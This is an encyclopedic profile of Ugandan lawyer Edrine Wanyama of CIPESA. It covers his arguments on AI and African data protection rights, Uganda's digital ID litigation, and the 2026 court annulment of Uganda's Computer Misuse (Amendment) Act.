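# Edrine Wanyama: Ugandan lawyer and legal officer at CIPESA

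## Who is Edrine Wanyama, and what do his published profiles say?

Edrine Wanyama is a Ugandan lawyer who works for the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a non-profit organisation in Kampala that researches and campaigns on information and communications technology (ICT) policy. He writes under his own name about how African states regulate personal data, artificial intelligence and online speech. Many of the laws he discusses are only a few years old, and courts are still testing them. In March 2026, Uganda's Constitutional Court annulled one of them, the Computer Misuse (Amendment) Act, 2022. CIPESA also takes part in court cases about such laws.

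### CIPESA

CIPESA was founded as a result of British aid policy. In a brief submitted to Uganda's High Court with two other organisations, CIPESA (2022) says it was founded in 2004 in response to *Louder Voices*, a report for Britain's Department for International Development. The report had found that Africans lacked easy, affordable and timely information about ICT issues, and that this hindered good policy making. In its annual report for 2020, CIPESA (2021) gives the year as 2005 and describes itself as one of two centres that grew out of the Catalysing Access to Information and Communications Technologies in Africa programme, which the same department funded. CIPESA has not reconciled the two dates, but the difference does not affect its later work.

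Most of that work is research, advocacy and training. CIPESA documents the laws and practices that affect internet users in Africa, lobbies governments and regulators about them, and teaches activists and journalists to protect their devices and accounts. In April 2020, it asked a United Nations special rapporteur to press states to dismantle the surveillance they had set up to fight the coronavirus and to destroy the data once it was no longer needed for that purpose. It also awards grants through its Africa Digital Rights Fund, which opened in April 2019 and paid out $355,000 in its first three rounds to 33 projects covering 34 countries. And it supports strategic litigation, meaning court cases chosen because the ruling could settle a question for many people besides the parties.

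CIPESA's annual programme also includes the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa. It chose Mauritius for the 2026 meeting. *Shaping the Agenda for the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa 2026* told applicants that good proposals had far outnumbered the available sessions. In July 2026, CIPESA joined Amnesty International, the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) and three other bodies in CPJ's *Submission to the United Nations Universal Periodic Review of Uganda* (2026). In the Universal Periodic Review, UN member states examine one another's human rights records.

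CIPESA has observer status with the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees how states apply the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. Observers can attend and speak at the Commission's public sessions but cannot vote.

CIPESA defends digital rights, which are human rights such as privacy, free expression and access to information as they apply online and to digital systems. Data protection law, one of the main tools for securing these rights, governs how organisations collect, use, store and share information about identifiable people. The person the information describes is the data subject, and the person or body that decides why and how to process it is the data controller. For example, when a bank records a new customer's address and fingerprints, the customer is the data subject and the bank is the data controller.

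Uganda's Data Protection and Privacy Act dates from 2019. As CIPESA and its partners told the High Court, the act's principles resemble those of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. A data controller must have a lawful basis and a stated purpose, collect only the data that purpose requires, keep the data accurate and secure, delete it once the purpose has passed, and be accountable for all of this. The Ugandan act also requires the data subject's consent.

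### Training

Wanyama is an advocate, which in Uganda means a lawyer admitted to practise before the courts. CIPESA's staff page lists his full title, "Advocate of the Courts of Judicature of the Republic of Uganda", and three legal qualifications.

Wanyama holds a Bachelor of Laws (LL.B) from Makerere University in Kampala and a Diploma in Legal Practice from the Law Development Centre. The LL.B is Uganda's academic law degree and does not by itself entitle a graduate to appear in court. Graduates normally need the diploma, which teaches the practical side of the profession, before applying to become advocates. The Centre for Human Rights at the University of Pretoria calls the diploma the "Bar Course" in *Adv Edward Ssemambo Mutekanga*, a profile of another Ugandan human rights lawyer.

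Wanyama also holds a Master of Laws (LL.M) from the University of Dar es Salaam in Tanzania. Ugandan advocates don't need this degree to practise. Lawyers take it to specialise or to move towards research, teaching and policy, and Wanyama's later career fits that pattern. CIPESA also lists leadership training with the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation with ties to the Social Democratic Party, but doesn't say when or where he took it.

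### From oil licensing to CIPESA

OGEL, a journal of energy law, has an earlier, undated author profile of him, *Edrine Wanyama*. When it was written, he was an advocate and had the Makerere degree and the diploma, but he was still studying for the LL.M at the Tanzanian-German Centre for Postgraduate Studies in Law in Dar es Salaam. OGEL describes him as "extensively engaged" in research on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, health and social security, and on civil and political rights, such as privacy, free speech and a fair trial.

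The profile probably dates from about 2015, when the journal published his article. In *A Critical Appraisal of the Legal Framework on Licensing*, Wanyama (2015) wrote that he expected Uganda's discovery of oil to bring jobs and change the country's social, economic and political life, with some harm to the communities affected. He argued that the industry therefore needed laws and regulations, which Uganda had begun to introduce in 2013. Oil is a long way from data protection, but in both this article and his writing on technology he examines whether a young body of law is adequate for a fast-moving industry.

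If the OGEL profile dates from 2015, he finished his master's degree around then or later. CIPESA says he had more than five years' professional experience in "awareness raising, advocacy and research in human rights, rule of law and democracy" before he joined, but names no earlier employer. It also doesn't give the year he joined, although it does for several of his colleagues on the same page. He was there by 4 November 2022, when he signed the High Court brief as CIPESA's Legal Officer.

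CIPESA's website lists Wanyama under two titles. He is "Programme Manager Legal" on the full staff page and "Legal Officer" on his individual profile, CIPESA's *Edrine Wanyama*, and in a shorter staff listing, CIPESA's *Staff*. None of the three pages is dated, but the full staff page includes colleagues who arrived in 2024, so CIPESA must have edited it since then. Wanyama used the title "Legal Officer" in 2022. Most likely, CIPESA promoted him and did not update the other two pages.

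The two biographies are identical except for his job title. CIPESA calls him a specialist in human rights, international law, non-profit law, the law of the East African Community (a regional bloc that includes Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania), and economic integration law, which concerns how such blocs merge their members' markets. The list omits data protection and technology law, the subjects on which he now publishes. CIPESA seems to have changed his title without revising the rest of the text, so the list may well describe his specialisms when he was hired.

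Wanyama (2024) discusses artificial intelligence and the rights of data subjects in Africa. Another of his signed articles covers the Cyber Security Act and the Cyber Crimes Act, which Zambia's parliament passed in April 2025. CIPESA reproduces that article on the same web page as its statement *Tanzania Should Restore Access to X and Desist from Further Internet Disruptions*.

He may also teach. In December 2025 Comfort Rutaya Muruhura submitted a Bachelor of Laws dissertation at Uganda Christian University, *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Data Protection and Privacy Act*, on whether Uganda's act protects privacy in practice. Muruhura (2025) thanks "my supervisor Mr. Edrine Wanyama". This is plausibly the same man, because the name matches and the dissertation's subject fits his work, as does its section on the Computer Misuse (Amendment) Act. But it is unconfirmed, since Muruhura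 gives no employer or other detail for the supervisor, and neither CIPESA nor OGEL mentions any university teaching.

### The 2022 digital identity application

The High Court brief is the clearest link between Wanyama and a data protection case. The case concerned Ndaga Muntu, Uganda's national digital identity system. Three Ugandan organisations, including the Initiative for Social and Economic Rights and Unwanted Witness, had sued the Attorney General and the National Identification and Registration Authority (NIRA), which runs the system. CIPESA, the international digital rights group Access Now and the free expression group ARTICLE 19 then applied to take part as *amici curiae*, "friends of the court" who offer expertise without being parties to the case.

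The chief operating officer signed for Access Now, a regional director for ARTICLE 19, and Wanyama for CIPESA. His signature shows that he represented CIPESA in the matter, but not which passages he drafted, if any, so the arguments that follow belong to the three organisations jointly.

They begin with what a digital identity system collects. At enrolment, it takes biometric data such as fingerprints, iris patterns or images of the face. A person can't replace a stolen fingerprint the way they can a password, and the brief quotes Kenya's High Court as saying that misuse of such data is irreversible. Each time someone proves their identity to claim a benefit or open an account, the system can also log who asked, when, where and with what result. Over the years, those entries form a dossier on the person's life. The Philippine Supreme Court ruled against a similar scheme in 1998, calling such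 a store of information "a covert invitation to misuse".

The three organisations then ask when a state may do this lawfully, using a test common in human rights law. Any limit on privacy must rest on a clear law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate, so that no less intrusive measure would work. They illustrate the test with foreign judgments. Kenya's High Court objected in 2020 that the government was collecting personal data without a comprehensive legal framework. Taiwan's constitutional court found in 2005 that fingerprints were not needed to stop false applications for identity cards, since existing information could already verify a person's identity.

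These rulings are more mixed than the organisations suggest in their brief. In the main text, they write that the Supreme Court of Mauritius "struck down" that country's scheme, but in a footnote they explain more exactly that the court accepted compulsory fingerprinting as a proportionate way to prevent identity fraud and rejected storing the fingerprints indefinitely. India's Supreme Court likewise kept the country's Aadhaar system for some services, but barred private companies from demanding the number on the basis of a contract alone and forbade its compulsory use where that would deny children schooling. Together, the cases support limiting a digital identity system better than they support abolishing it, and the organisations go on to request mostly limits.

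The case is strongest on Uganda's own statutes. Parliament gave the identity system a legal basis in the 2015 Registration of Persons Act, four years before the country had a data protection act. The later act left biometric data out of its list of "special personal data", which requires extra care, so a controller who holds a Ugandan's fingerprints has no additional duty to safeguard them. The 2015 act also lets the state use the register for national security and for any other purpose the internal affairs minister may decide on, and the authorities have relied on that provision to justify access by police and security officers. The organisations argue that people who know this will watch what they say, whether or not anyone is monitoring them, which they call a chilling effect on free expression.

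The brief also makes an argument about consent, the foundation of data protection law in Uganda and much of the world. Enrolment is compulsory for Ugandans who want state benefits or subsidies. Someone who must hand over fingerprints to receive a payment they depend on has not meaningfully consented, and the brief asks the court to consider whether consent can be free at all in those conditions. This argument connects the two groups of rights in Wanyama's student profile, since people must give up privacy to receive social security. However, the evidence of people going without food rations, pensions or school meals comes from India. The brief gives no comparable cases from Uganda, although it lists the effect on economic, social and cultural rights among the questions that the parties had not fully addressed.

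They close with five requests to the court:

- to consider whether Ndaga Muntu is lawful under Ugandan law and international human rights law;
- to find that it should not be compulsory;
- to have the Attorney General see to a review of the 2015 act, so that it agrees with the data protection act of 2019;
- to direct the government and NIRA to run the system in compliance with the 2019 act;
- to order a yearly audit by data security and privacy experts independent of NIRA, with a public report.

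## What does he argue about artificial intelligence and data protection in Africa?

Wanyama's main statement on the subject is *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Data Protection and Privacy in Africa*, a short article that CIPESA published on its website in May 2024. In it, he argues that AI endangers nearly every right that African data protection laws give individuals, and that it is unclear how governments would deal with the resulting breaches.

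The article presents a longer brief from the same month, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Data Protection and Privacy* (2024), for which CIPESA names no author. Much of the brief's wording reappears in the article, so Wanyama may well have written both, but he signed only the article.

He starts from the law as it stood in 2024, when at least 36 African countries had data protection laws. The Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cyber security and personal data protection, had come into force in June 2023, nine years after the Union adopted it. But no African country had a law specific to AI. Even the countries he lists as front-runners (Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius and Rwanda) had only policies or strategic plans.

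This contrast overstates the gap, because general data protection laws also cover personal data that AI systems process. Many of these laws restrict automated decision-making, in which a computer system makes decisions about people without human involvement. Writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Dorcas Tsebee and Ridwan Oloyede counted 39 African data protection laws in about 2024, of which 35 recognised a right not to be subject to such decisions. Regulators were already using their powers. In 2023 Senegal's regulator refused to let a company monitor employees with facial recognition, and Kenya's suspended Worldcoin, a digital identity project that scanned people's irises.

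In most African states, data protection law was the only binding domestic law on automated decisions, as Davis and Trott point out in the *African Journal on Privacy & Data Protection*. Legal protection against such decisions therefore depends heavily on whether the individual rights in those laws still work when software handles the data. Wanyama devotes most of his article to that question.

### Six rights and a refused loan

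Wanyama discusses the rights one at a time and gives no worked examples, so a hypothetical one may help. A market trader in Kampala applies for a loan through a lender's phone app. The app collects her repayment history, mobile-money transactions and contact list. A model turns these into a score, and the app rejects her application within seconds, without any employee looking at it.

She can begin by using her right of access and information to learn why the lender collects her data, who controls it and which categories it covers. Wanyama doubts that AI can deliver this, arguing that such requests need skilled staff and that AI systems can do only the tasks their makers built into them. That is a fair description of a credit-scoring model, but it was already a poor description of general-purpose chatbots in May 2024 and is less accurate now. The remaining risk is that the lender may choose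 to have a chatbot handle requests without ever connecting it to the scores. CIPESA comes closer to this in the brief, where it warns that some categories of personal information may be left out of what people can see.

The trader can also object to the processing of all or part of her data. She might accept the lender checking her past loans but not reading her contacts. Wanyama writes that AI may make objecting difficult and may not guarantee that data is accurate or that processing is lawful and limited to its purpose. CIPESA explains that AI cannot distinguish accurate data from inaccurate data, or lawful processing from unlawful. But the lender chooses the model's inputs. If it designed a score that can't be calculated without a contact list, her objection will fail however capable the software is.

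Wanyama is most persuasive on automated decisions. The right not to be subject to them is meant to stop a company or public body from deciding something important about a person by technology alone, which is what the app did. He argues that AI may interpret data inaccurately or unfairly, and so discriminate by tribe, race, gender, religion or political inclination. CIPESA adds that people cannot question a decision when no human took part in it.

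Neither text offers African data on this point, but later evidence supports the worry. *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor*, published by the Nigerian technology publication TechCabal, cites a July 2025 audit of ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. The auditors found consistent bias against small businesses led by women. At one large Nigerian digital lender, the training data led to a loan approval rate 23% lower for women, although women had a 17% better repayment record than men. Human review, the usual remedy, can miss this bias because it shows up only when someone compares thousands of decisions, and a loan officer who reviews the trader's file sees a single refusal that may not look wrong.

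Under the rights to rectification and erasure, a data subject can have inaccurate, outdated or misleading data corrected, and can ask the controller to stop processing data or erase it. The trader, for example, could seek to correct a file that shows a default on a loan she repaid. Wanyama writes that AI "may not fully comprehend this right" and that a human has to diagnose what is wrong with the data. CIPESA adds that the system may act late or never, treat some people's requests worse than others', or erase the wrong records.

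CIPESA only touches on a harder problem when it says that complex systems may not comply accurately with erasure. The lender can easily correct the trader's file and run her score again. But if it trained its model on the false default, deleting the entry doesn't change the model, because training has already adjusted the model's internal numbers to fit that entry. The reliable fix is to retrain all or part of the model without her record. Machine unlearning techniques are quicker, but it is difficult to confirm that they have removed everything. One trader's record among thousands hardly affects a credit model. The problem is more serious for language models, which can memorise personal details from their training text and repeat them.

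Portability is the right to receive one's data in a simple, machine-readable format and take it elsewhere. It would let the trader take her repayment history to a rival lender. Wanyama fears that AI systems will transfer data indiscriminately, send the wrong data, or lock people in because their designers made it impossible to leave. In CIPESA's banking example, an automated transfer includes how often a customer makes transactions, which the recipient has no need to know. These risks are real but have little to do with AI, because an ordinary export function can also send too much, and companies locked customers in long before they used machine learning. The trader may not have a right to portability, since CIPESA notes that some African data protection laws leave it out.

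If the lender has broken the law, the trader has a right to an effective remedy. Wanyama argues that a human must decide whether a violation took place. AI is "largely untrained on how rules of remedy are applied", he writes, and may not understand various languages, unusual procedures or different conceptions of justice. But hardly anyone had proposed that African regulators leave this decision to AI. The trader's main difficulty would come earlier, because she would need to find out why the model refused her before she could complain.

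CIPESA concedes that with further progress AI "will entertain and decisively determine cases of data breaches" and issue remedies, which Wanyama leaves out of his article. Better systems could overcome the objection to AI deciding these cases if the problem is that AI is opaque and poorly adapted to local languages and procedures, but not if people are entitled to have another person judge their complaint. Neither Wanyama nor CIPESA says which view they hold.

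### Whose duty is it?

Wanyama often asks whether AI can observe, guarantee or comprehend a right. Taken literally, this is the wrong test, because data protection law places its duties on the data controller, which in the trader's case is the lender. Uganda's act holds the controller accountable for meeting those duties, so a lender can't excuse itself by saying that its model failed to understand erasure.

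CIPESA says nearly the same in the brief, writing that most laws require data controllers to take reasonable steps, including technical measures, when someone asks them to delete unlawful or inaccurate data. Wanyama's article has no equivalent sentence. Ugandan practice since then is consistent with the brief. In July 2025, Uganda secured its first criminal conviction over personal data, and a director of a digital lender that had used data without consent went to prison, according to WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026).

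Wanyama's wording can be defended as shorthand, and CIPESA's recommendations support that reading because they address people and organisations throughout. Most of his points still hold when reworded as claims about people and organisations. For example, "AI may not comprehend erasure" becomes "a controller may buy a system from which it cannot erase anything", which is a sensible warning that a regulator can act on. But the shorthand obscures when the breach happens. In the trader's case, it happened when the lender chose the system, months before she applied.

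In the article, Wanyama closes with a general call for governments, developers, service providers, civil society and academics to balance innovation with privacy. The brief is more specific. CIPESA asks governments to:

- give people the information about AI that they need to make decisions about their data;
- hold users of AI accountable at every stage, with risk assessments;
- invest in research on AI that respects privacy;
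- adopt policies and laws that regulate AI openly.

It recommends that developers protect data subjects' rights when collecting and processing data, and have their systems constantly audited for bias and compliance with data protection standards. Anyone who wants to process data with AI should first carry out a privacy impact assessment, which identifies possible harms and ways to prevent them. Automated decisions should be very strictly limited, with human intervention where needed to correct an injustice. Civil society and universities should campaign for ethical use, produce evidence and train people to recognise the risks.

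The audits would catch what the loan officer misses, and an impact assessment comes at the right time, before the lender commits itself. But CIPESA doesn't say who should carry out the audits, who should see the results or what should happen to a company that skips them. It also makes no recommendation about the budgets and staff of data protection authorities, although Tsebee and Oloyede identified regulators' shortage of money and people who understand AI as a main weakness.

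### African AI rules since 2024

More countries now have data protection laws than when Wanyama wrote. About 44 of the African Union's 55 members had one in December 2025, according to Raji's *Enforcement of Data Protection Laws in Africa* (2026). Liberia's president has since signed a data protection act (allAfrica, *Liberia*, 2026).

Some governments are also writing AI rules into these laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa’s Data Protection Reforms*, published in March 2026, compares reforms in Angola, Botswana, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria and Seychelles. Only some of these reforms fit TechCabal's description of them as a "backdoor" way to regulate AI. Botswana and Seychelles mainly wanted enforceable laws, Mauritius wants to attract outsourcing business, and one of the Nigerian bills would only make social media companies open local offices. According to the Forum, the drafts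 that deal with AI directly are Angola's and Ghana's.

Angola's draft addresses situations like the trader's. A lender would need her consent to process credit data. She could refuse a fully automated evaluation that might count against her, and the lender would have to explain its algorithm and criteria. If the lender turned her down because of a credit report, it would have to tell her so, name the source and let her see the report. Under other provisions, she could challenge an AI system's decision and demand that a human take part.

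The draft's general right against automated decisions is weak, though, because it doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, and someone who needs a loan will usually consent. CIPESA warned in its 2024 brief that people may have "no option but to surrender data to AI systems" to obtain services. It had made a similar argument about forced consent to Uganda's High Court.

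Ghana's bill is broader and would require automated decisions to be explainable, open to challenge and subject to human oversight, whereas the 2012 act required only that people be told about them. The African Union has also announced plans to revise the Malabo Convention.

Separate AI laws have made slower progress. The Future of Privacy Forum found no African law specific to high-risk AI in its March 2026 survey. By June, Kenya and Ethiopia had tabled draft AI laws, and Morocco, Egypt and Nigeria were considering them. Kenya's bill would have created an AI commissioner who could register and audit AI systems and investigate complaints, and it set fines of up to 5 million shillings or a share of turnover. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that a Senate committee rejected the bill in October because it thought the penalties too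 harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. On 4 December, Whitehead reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (2026) that the committee wants legislation to wait for a national policy.

Elsewhere, governments have continued to prefer policies and institutions to statutes, so Wanyama's 2024 observation still holds. Rwanda, another of his front-runners, approved a national AI agency in June, according to Whitehead's *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* (2026). South Africa published a draft AI policy and then withdrew it because of material that an AI system had made up, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (March & April 2026)*. By November its MPs were considering a dedicated AI act, but the officials redrafting the policy told the MPs that they had no mandate to brief them, according to Whitehead's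 *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (2026).

The technology law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, in an analysis that allAfrica (2026) republished, agree that Africa needs AI legislation but question what more laws will achieve while governments leave existing ones largely unenforced. Many countries with data protection acts have no regulator, or one without the means to act. They also object that Kenya and Ethiopia copied the European Union's approach, which sorts AI systems by risk and assumes well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights.

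This challenges the CIPESA brief, which calls for new AI laws, more than Wanyama's article, where he calls for applying measures as well as adopting them. Enforcement is also improving. WeeTracker, citing a report by the payments company Yellow Card, counts 39 fully operational data protection authorities. But the Ugandan conviction did not require an AI law, which supports Yilma and Mutung'u's order of priorities. The trader would gain more from a regulator that answers her complaint than from a new statute.

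### His later statements on data protection

Wanyama has also come to pay more attention to institutions. In early 2025 the Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet), a technology policy think tank, convened a roundtable in East Africa on making the region's data rules compatible. Wanyama said there that talk of harmonisation was premature while states were at different levels: "Some of the countries do not have the laws." In KICTANet's *Harmonizing Data Governance in Africa*, David Indeje also reports Wanyama's view that the countries' institutions differ in their capacity to manage personal data, and that civil society groups need clear governance structures and training to hold anyone to account.

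The August 2024 Biometric Update article *Ugandan MPs pressed to vote laws that protect personal data* covers a CIPESA meeting with 20 Ugandan MPs. It attributes the organisers' views to CIPESA and does not name or quote Wanyama.

His most concrete writing on data protection, from about October 2026, concerns Uganda's digital number plates. The government is introducing them under the Intelligent Transport Monitoring System, which it justifies as a way to fight crime and manage traffic. In *CIPESA Submits Comments to Parliament on Uganda’s Digital Number Plate Project*, Wanyama sets out CIPESA's case that Parliament should treat the project as a large surveillance system. The plates could allow the state to identify vehicles automatically, follow them and their occupants in real time, and link the results to other government databases. People who expect to be tracked may hesitate to travel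 to a meeting or a protest. Foreign contractors and data processing abroad add a security risk.

The article is not about AI, but it applies the remedies in the 2024 brief to a specific project. CIPESA had recommended impact assessments in general, and Wanyama now objects that nobody has published one for this project. He wants independent privacy and security audits before any further rollout of similar projects, statutory limits on how the data is used, oversight by judges and more powers for Uganda's Personal Data Protection Office. He also wants Parliament to obtain the system's technical design, data-flow maps, retention schedules and contract terms. That demand matters most, because public information is inconsistent about whether the plates use SIM chips, GPS trackers or Bluetooth beacons. A Bluetooth beacon reveals a car's position only to a nearby receiver, while a GPS tracker with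 a SIM chip can report it from almost anywhere with a phone signal. Until the government discloses the design, nobody outside the project can tell how much surveillance the plates make possible.

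## What does he argue about computer crime law and free expression online?

Wanyama objects to vaguely worded laws that punish online speech, and he doubts that a court victory is enough to get rid of them. He makes both points in *CIPESA Welcomes the Annulment of Sections of Uganda’s Computer Misuse Act*, a March 2026 article on the Constitutional Court ruling that annulled the Computer Misuse (Amendment) Act, 2022. He discloses that CIPESA was one of the petitioners, so he has an interest in the case.

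The dispute goes back to the Computer Misuse Act of 2011, which dealt with hacking and electronic fraud but also made "offensive communication" a crime under section 25. Anyone who repeatedly used electronic messages to disturb another person's peace, quiet or privacy, with no legitimate purpose, could go to prison for a year. Andrew Karamagi and Robert Shaka challenged the section in *Constitutional Petition No. 5 of 2016*, and the Constitutional Court struck it down in January 2023. Justice Kenneth Kakuru, who wrote the lead judgment, called the wording "vague, overly broad and ambiguous" and objected that it let the police choose what counted as offensive. In *A Section of Uganda’s Computer Misuse Act Outlawed!*, written for CIPESA, Juliet Nanfuka (2023) welcomed the ruling but warned that Parliament had already added new speech offences to the same law.

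### The 2022 offences

Parliament passed those additions in September 2022, and President Yoweri Museveni signed them the next month. In the numbering of the 2023 edition of Uganda's laws, which the court later used, the disputed sections made it a crime to:

- access or intercept another person's data, record their voice or image, or share information about them, without authorisation (section 11);
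- share information about a child without the consent of a parent, guardian or other authorised person (section 23);
- share anything likely to ridicule or demean a person, create divisions, or promote hostility towards a tribe, religion or gender (section 26);
- send someone unsolicited information, unless it was in the public interest (section 27);
- share malicious information about someone (section 28);
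- publish prohibited material on social media under a false identity (section 29).

The maximum sentence was seven years according to CPJ's *Uganda declares criminal defamation unconstitutional, strikes down cybercrime law* (2026), but ten according to Rodney Muhumuza's October 2022 report for the *Washington Post*, which CIPESA republished. The figures probably refer to different offences, because Muhumuza mentions unauthorised access and sharing, while CPJ describes the bans on ridicule and on unsolicited or malicious information.

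Wanyama calls the provisions "overly broad, vaguely worded" and says their penalties are too severe. He gives no examples of the broad wording, but almost any first email to a stranger is unsolicited, and a political cartoon is meant to ridicule. His complaint about the penalties is also justified, since a malicious post carries seven years in prison, compared with two for criminal libel and one for offensive communication.

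He adds that the authorities used the law against journalists, human rights defenders and political opponents, and that in 2024 people faced charges of spreading malicious information on X and insulting the president and his family. Kasule (2026) reports in *New Vision* that prosecutors charged the lawyer Hassan Male Mabirizi with malicious information and hate speech for calling two senior judges corrupt without offering evidence. Kisakye (2026) writes in *Uganda takes two steps forward, five steps back on digital rights* that a joint report by CIPESA and two partner organisations for Uganda's UN rights review describes arrests and sentences in 2024 and 2025 over posts that officials considered insulting.

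Wanyama also argues that Parliament ignored the precedent set in *Charles Onyango Obbo and Another v Attorney General*, the 2004 case in which Uganda's Supreme Court struck down the crime of publishing false news. The comparison is useful but inexact, because the 2022 Act punished malicious or unsolicited information whether or not it was false. Criminal libel is a closer match, and the Constitutional Court later ruled on that too.

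The lawmaker who brought the bill defended it as a protection for privacy. Muhumuza quotes his argument that people were abusing social media to share "unsolicited, false, malicious, hateful and unwarranted information". Supporters also said that existing laws did not specifically address social media. The aim is reasonable, and Wanyama, who wants African states to enforce data rights, could hardly object to it. But the offences went well beyond privacy, since they could cover a joke about a minister that disclosed nothing private. The Speaker of Parliament suggested that the bill was also meant to protect reputations when she announced the result of the vote and said that people who "play around with other people's names" must answer for it.

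In court, the Attorney General argued that each offence was clear and a justifiable limit on free expression in a democratic society. The judges did not rule on this argument.

### How the court annulled the Act

CIPESA had opposed the bill. In comments to Parliament's ICT committee, it accepted that the country had to address cybercrime but warned that overly broad offences would limit free expression and access to information. When Parliament passed the bill anyway, CIPESA and 13 other organisations and individuals petitioned the Constitutional Court. The court combined their petition with one from Alternative Digitalk Limited and 11 individuals, and another from the Uganda Law Society.

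Ashnah Kalemera, a CIPESA programme manager, swore an affidavit in support. Justice Irene Mulyagonja's lead judgment in *Consolidated Constitutional Petitions No. 34, 37 & 42 of 2022* (2026) does not list Wanyama among the advocates or witnesses. He may have worked on the case behind the scenes, but the judgment contains no evidence that he did.

All five judges agreed that Parliament had voted improperly. Article 88 of the constitution lets Parliament set its own quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present, and Parliament chose one third of the members entitled to vote. Article 89 requires a majority of those present and voting. Under rule 24(3) of Parliament's Rules of Procedure, the Speaker must check before every vote that enough members are present. If they are not, she must suspend the sitting for 15 minutes and have the bell rung to summon more.

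The official record of 8 September 2022 shows no such check and no count of the members present or the votes on either side, only the phrase "Question put and agreed to". Yet MP Gorreth Namugga had presented a minority report against the bill during the same sitting, and others had supported her.

The Attorney General replied that the petitioners had not shown how many members were missing. Mulyagonja held that proving a negative requires less evidence than usual, and that the petitioners had produced enough to require an answer from the government. The government answered with an affidavit in which the clerk to Parliament stated that the process had been lawful and attached the incomplete record. No MP had complained at the time, but this made no difference because the rule puts the duty on the Speaker. The court had annulled a 1999 referendum law and a later narcotics law for similar failures.

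Parliament had also breached articles 88 and 89 by breaking rule 24(3), so the whole Act was void. The judges did not need to find out how many members had been in the chamber, because the failure to check was enough. Mulyagonja then saw "no need" to test the six offences against the constitution's guarantees of free expression, and the court permanently barred the government from enforcing those offences.

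Wanyama reports all this correctly, unlike some of the press. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026), published on the day of the ruling, mistakenly reports that the judges found the offences vague and prone to abuse, which was the petitioners' argument.

The judges did rule on the merits of one speech offence, criminal libel under sections 162 and 163 of the Penal Code, which the Law Society had also challenged. The same court had held in 2009 that the offence was compatible with the constitution's articles on free expression, so Mulyagonja tested it against Uganda's treaty obligations instead.

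Section 163 covered any statement likely to injure a person's reputation by exposing them to "hatred, contempt or ridicule", or likely to damage them in their trade or profession. Mulyagonja found this too vague for people to know in advance what they could publish, and therefore contrary to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. She also read article 9 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights with a 2019 declaration by the African Commission, under which states should replace criminal libel with civil penalties. She accepted that protecting reputations was a legitimate aim, but found imprisonment a disproportionate way to pursue it. Victims of libel can already sue for damages, and the fear of prison leads journalists to censor themselves.

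### Could Parliament pass the offences again?

Wanyama welcomes the ruling but warns that it "largely focused on procedural issues", which leaves Parliament free to pass similar provisions if it follows the rules next time. He is right about the 2022 Act. UBC's *Govt drops appeal on Computer Misuse Act ruling* (2026) reports that in a letter of 18 March, the day after the ruling, Attorney General Kiryowa Kiwanuka advised against an appeal and recommended sending the law back to Parliament to correct the procedure. Kiwanuka also directed that prosecutions and new arrests under the annulled sections should stop, but people already serving sentences would not benefit.

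George Musisi, one of the petitioners' lawyers, told CPJ that Parliament had previously brought back a law the court had annulled on procedural grounds, the Anti-Homosexuality Act.

Wanyama does not mention that the quorum argument came partly from CIPESA's own petition. The Law Society also raised it, but Alternative Digitalk and its co-petitioners did not. The argument was still sensible, because it removed all six offences at once, whereas a review of their content might have saved some of them, such as the ban on sharing information about children without consent. But Parliament can get around the ruling by passing the same offences again with a confirmed quorum.

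His caution does not extend to criminal libel. The court struck down section 162 of the Penal Code because of the content of the offence, so a second vote in Parliament could not simply restore it. UBC mistakenly reports that the court struck down this section, too, because Parliament had not checked its quorum.

The libel finding also makes parts of the 2022 Act harder to revive. Mulyagonja observed that section 28, on malicious information, had much the same effect as criminal libel. Section 26 punished material likely to "ridicule" someone, one of the terms in the libel definition that she found too vague. Eron Kiiza, another of the petitioners' lawyers, told CPJ that a new version would be "bound to suffer the same fate as criminal libel". His prediction is plausible for these two sections, and Kakuru's 2023 judgment on offensive communication supports it. It is less certain for the offences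 on children's information and false identities, which have little to do with reputation. Wanyama does not discuss how far either substantive ruling would constrain a new law.

However, even a ruling on substance may not last. Kenya's High Court struck down criminal defamation in 2017, but a 2018 law brought back prison terms for false news that injures a person's reputation, and a court did not annul that provision until March 2026. Ugandan courts are also slow. Petitioners challenged the 2022 Act within weeks of its signing and waited more than three years for judgment, and the section 25 case took more than six. If Parliament passed the offences again, the police could use them for years before a court ruled on the merits, which is a stronger reason for concern than the one Wanyama gives.

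No replacement bill seems to have reached Parliament by early December 2026, but pressure for one is growing. Uganda Online's *MPs Push for Urgent Legal Reforms to Tackle Digital and Domestic Violence* (2026) reports that MPs want the Computer Misuse Act and the Penal Code updated to deal with violence against women. Linda Auma, who chairs the Uganda Women Parliamentary Association, said the existing laws are poorly suited to sextortion, the sharing of intimate images without consent, and abusive political trolling. Parliament could define the first two narrowly, but "trolling" is much harder to separate from ordinary political insult, and an offence based on it could bring back the problems of section 26.

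Prosecutors can also still use the older law, the Computer Misuse Act of 2011. Neither court decision removed its offence of cyber harassment, under which a court convicted the academic Stella Nyanzi in 2019 after she insulted the president on social media. In June 2026, the journalist Timothy Kalyegira faced charges under the Act over posts on X, according to a *Nile Post* report on allAfrica. Neither the posts nor the exact charges were public at the time, so the case does not show that the police defied the ruling. But because the older law is still in force, Wanyama's remark that the ruling offers "no ultimate guarantee" of free expression applies even if Parliament never passes another bill.

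### His proposals

Wanyama asks Parliament to consult widely on proposed laws, assess their effects on human rights, and align national law with regional and international standards. He also wants the authorities to carry out the court's orders decisively, and campaigners to keep up the pressure.

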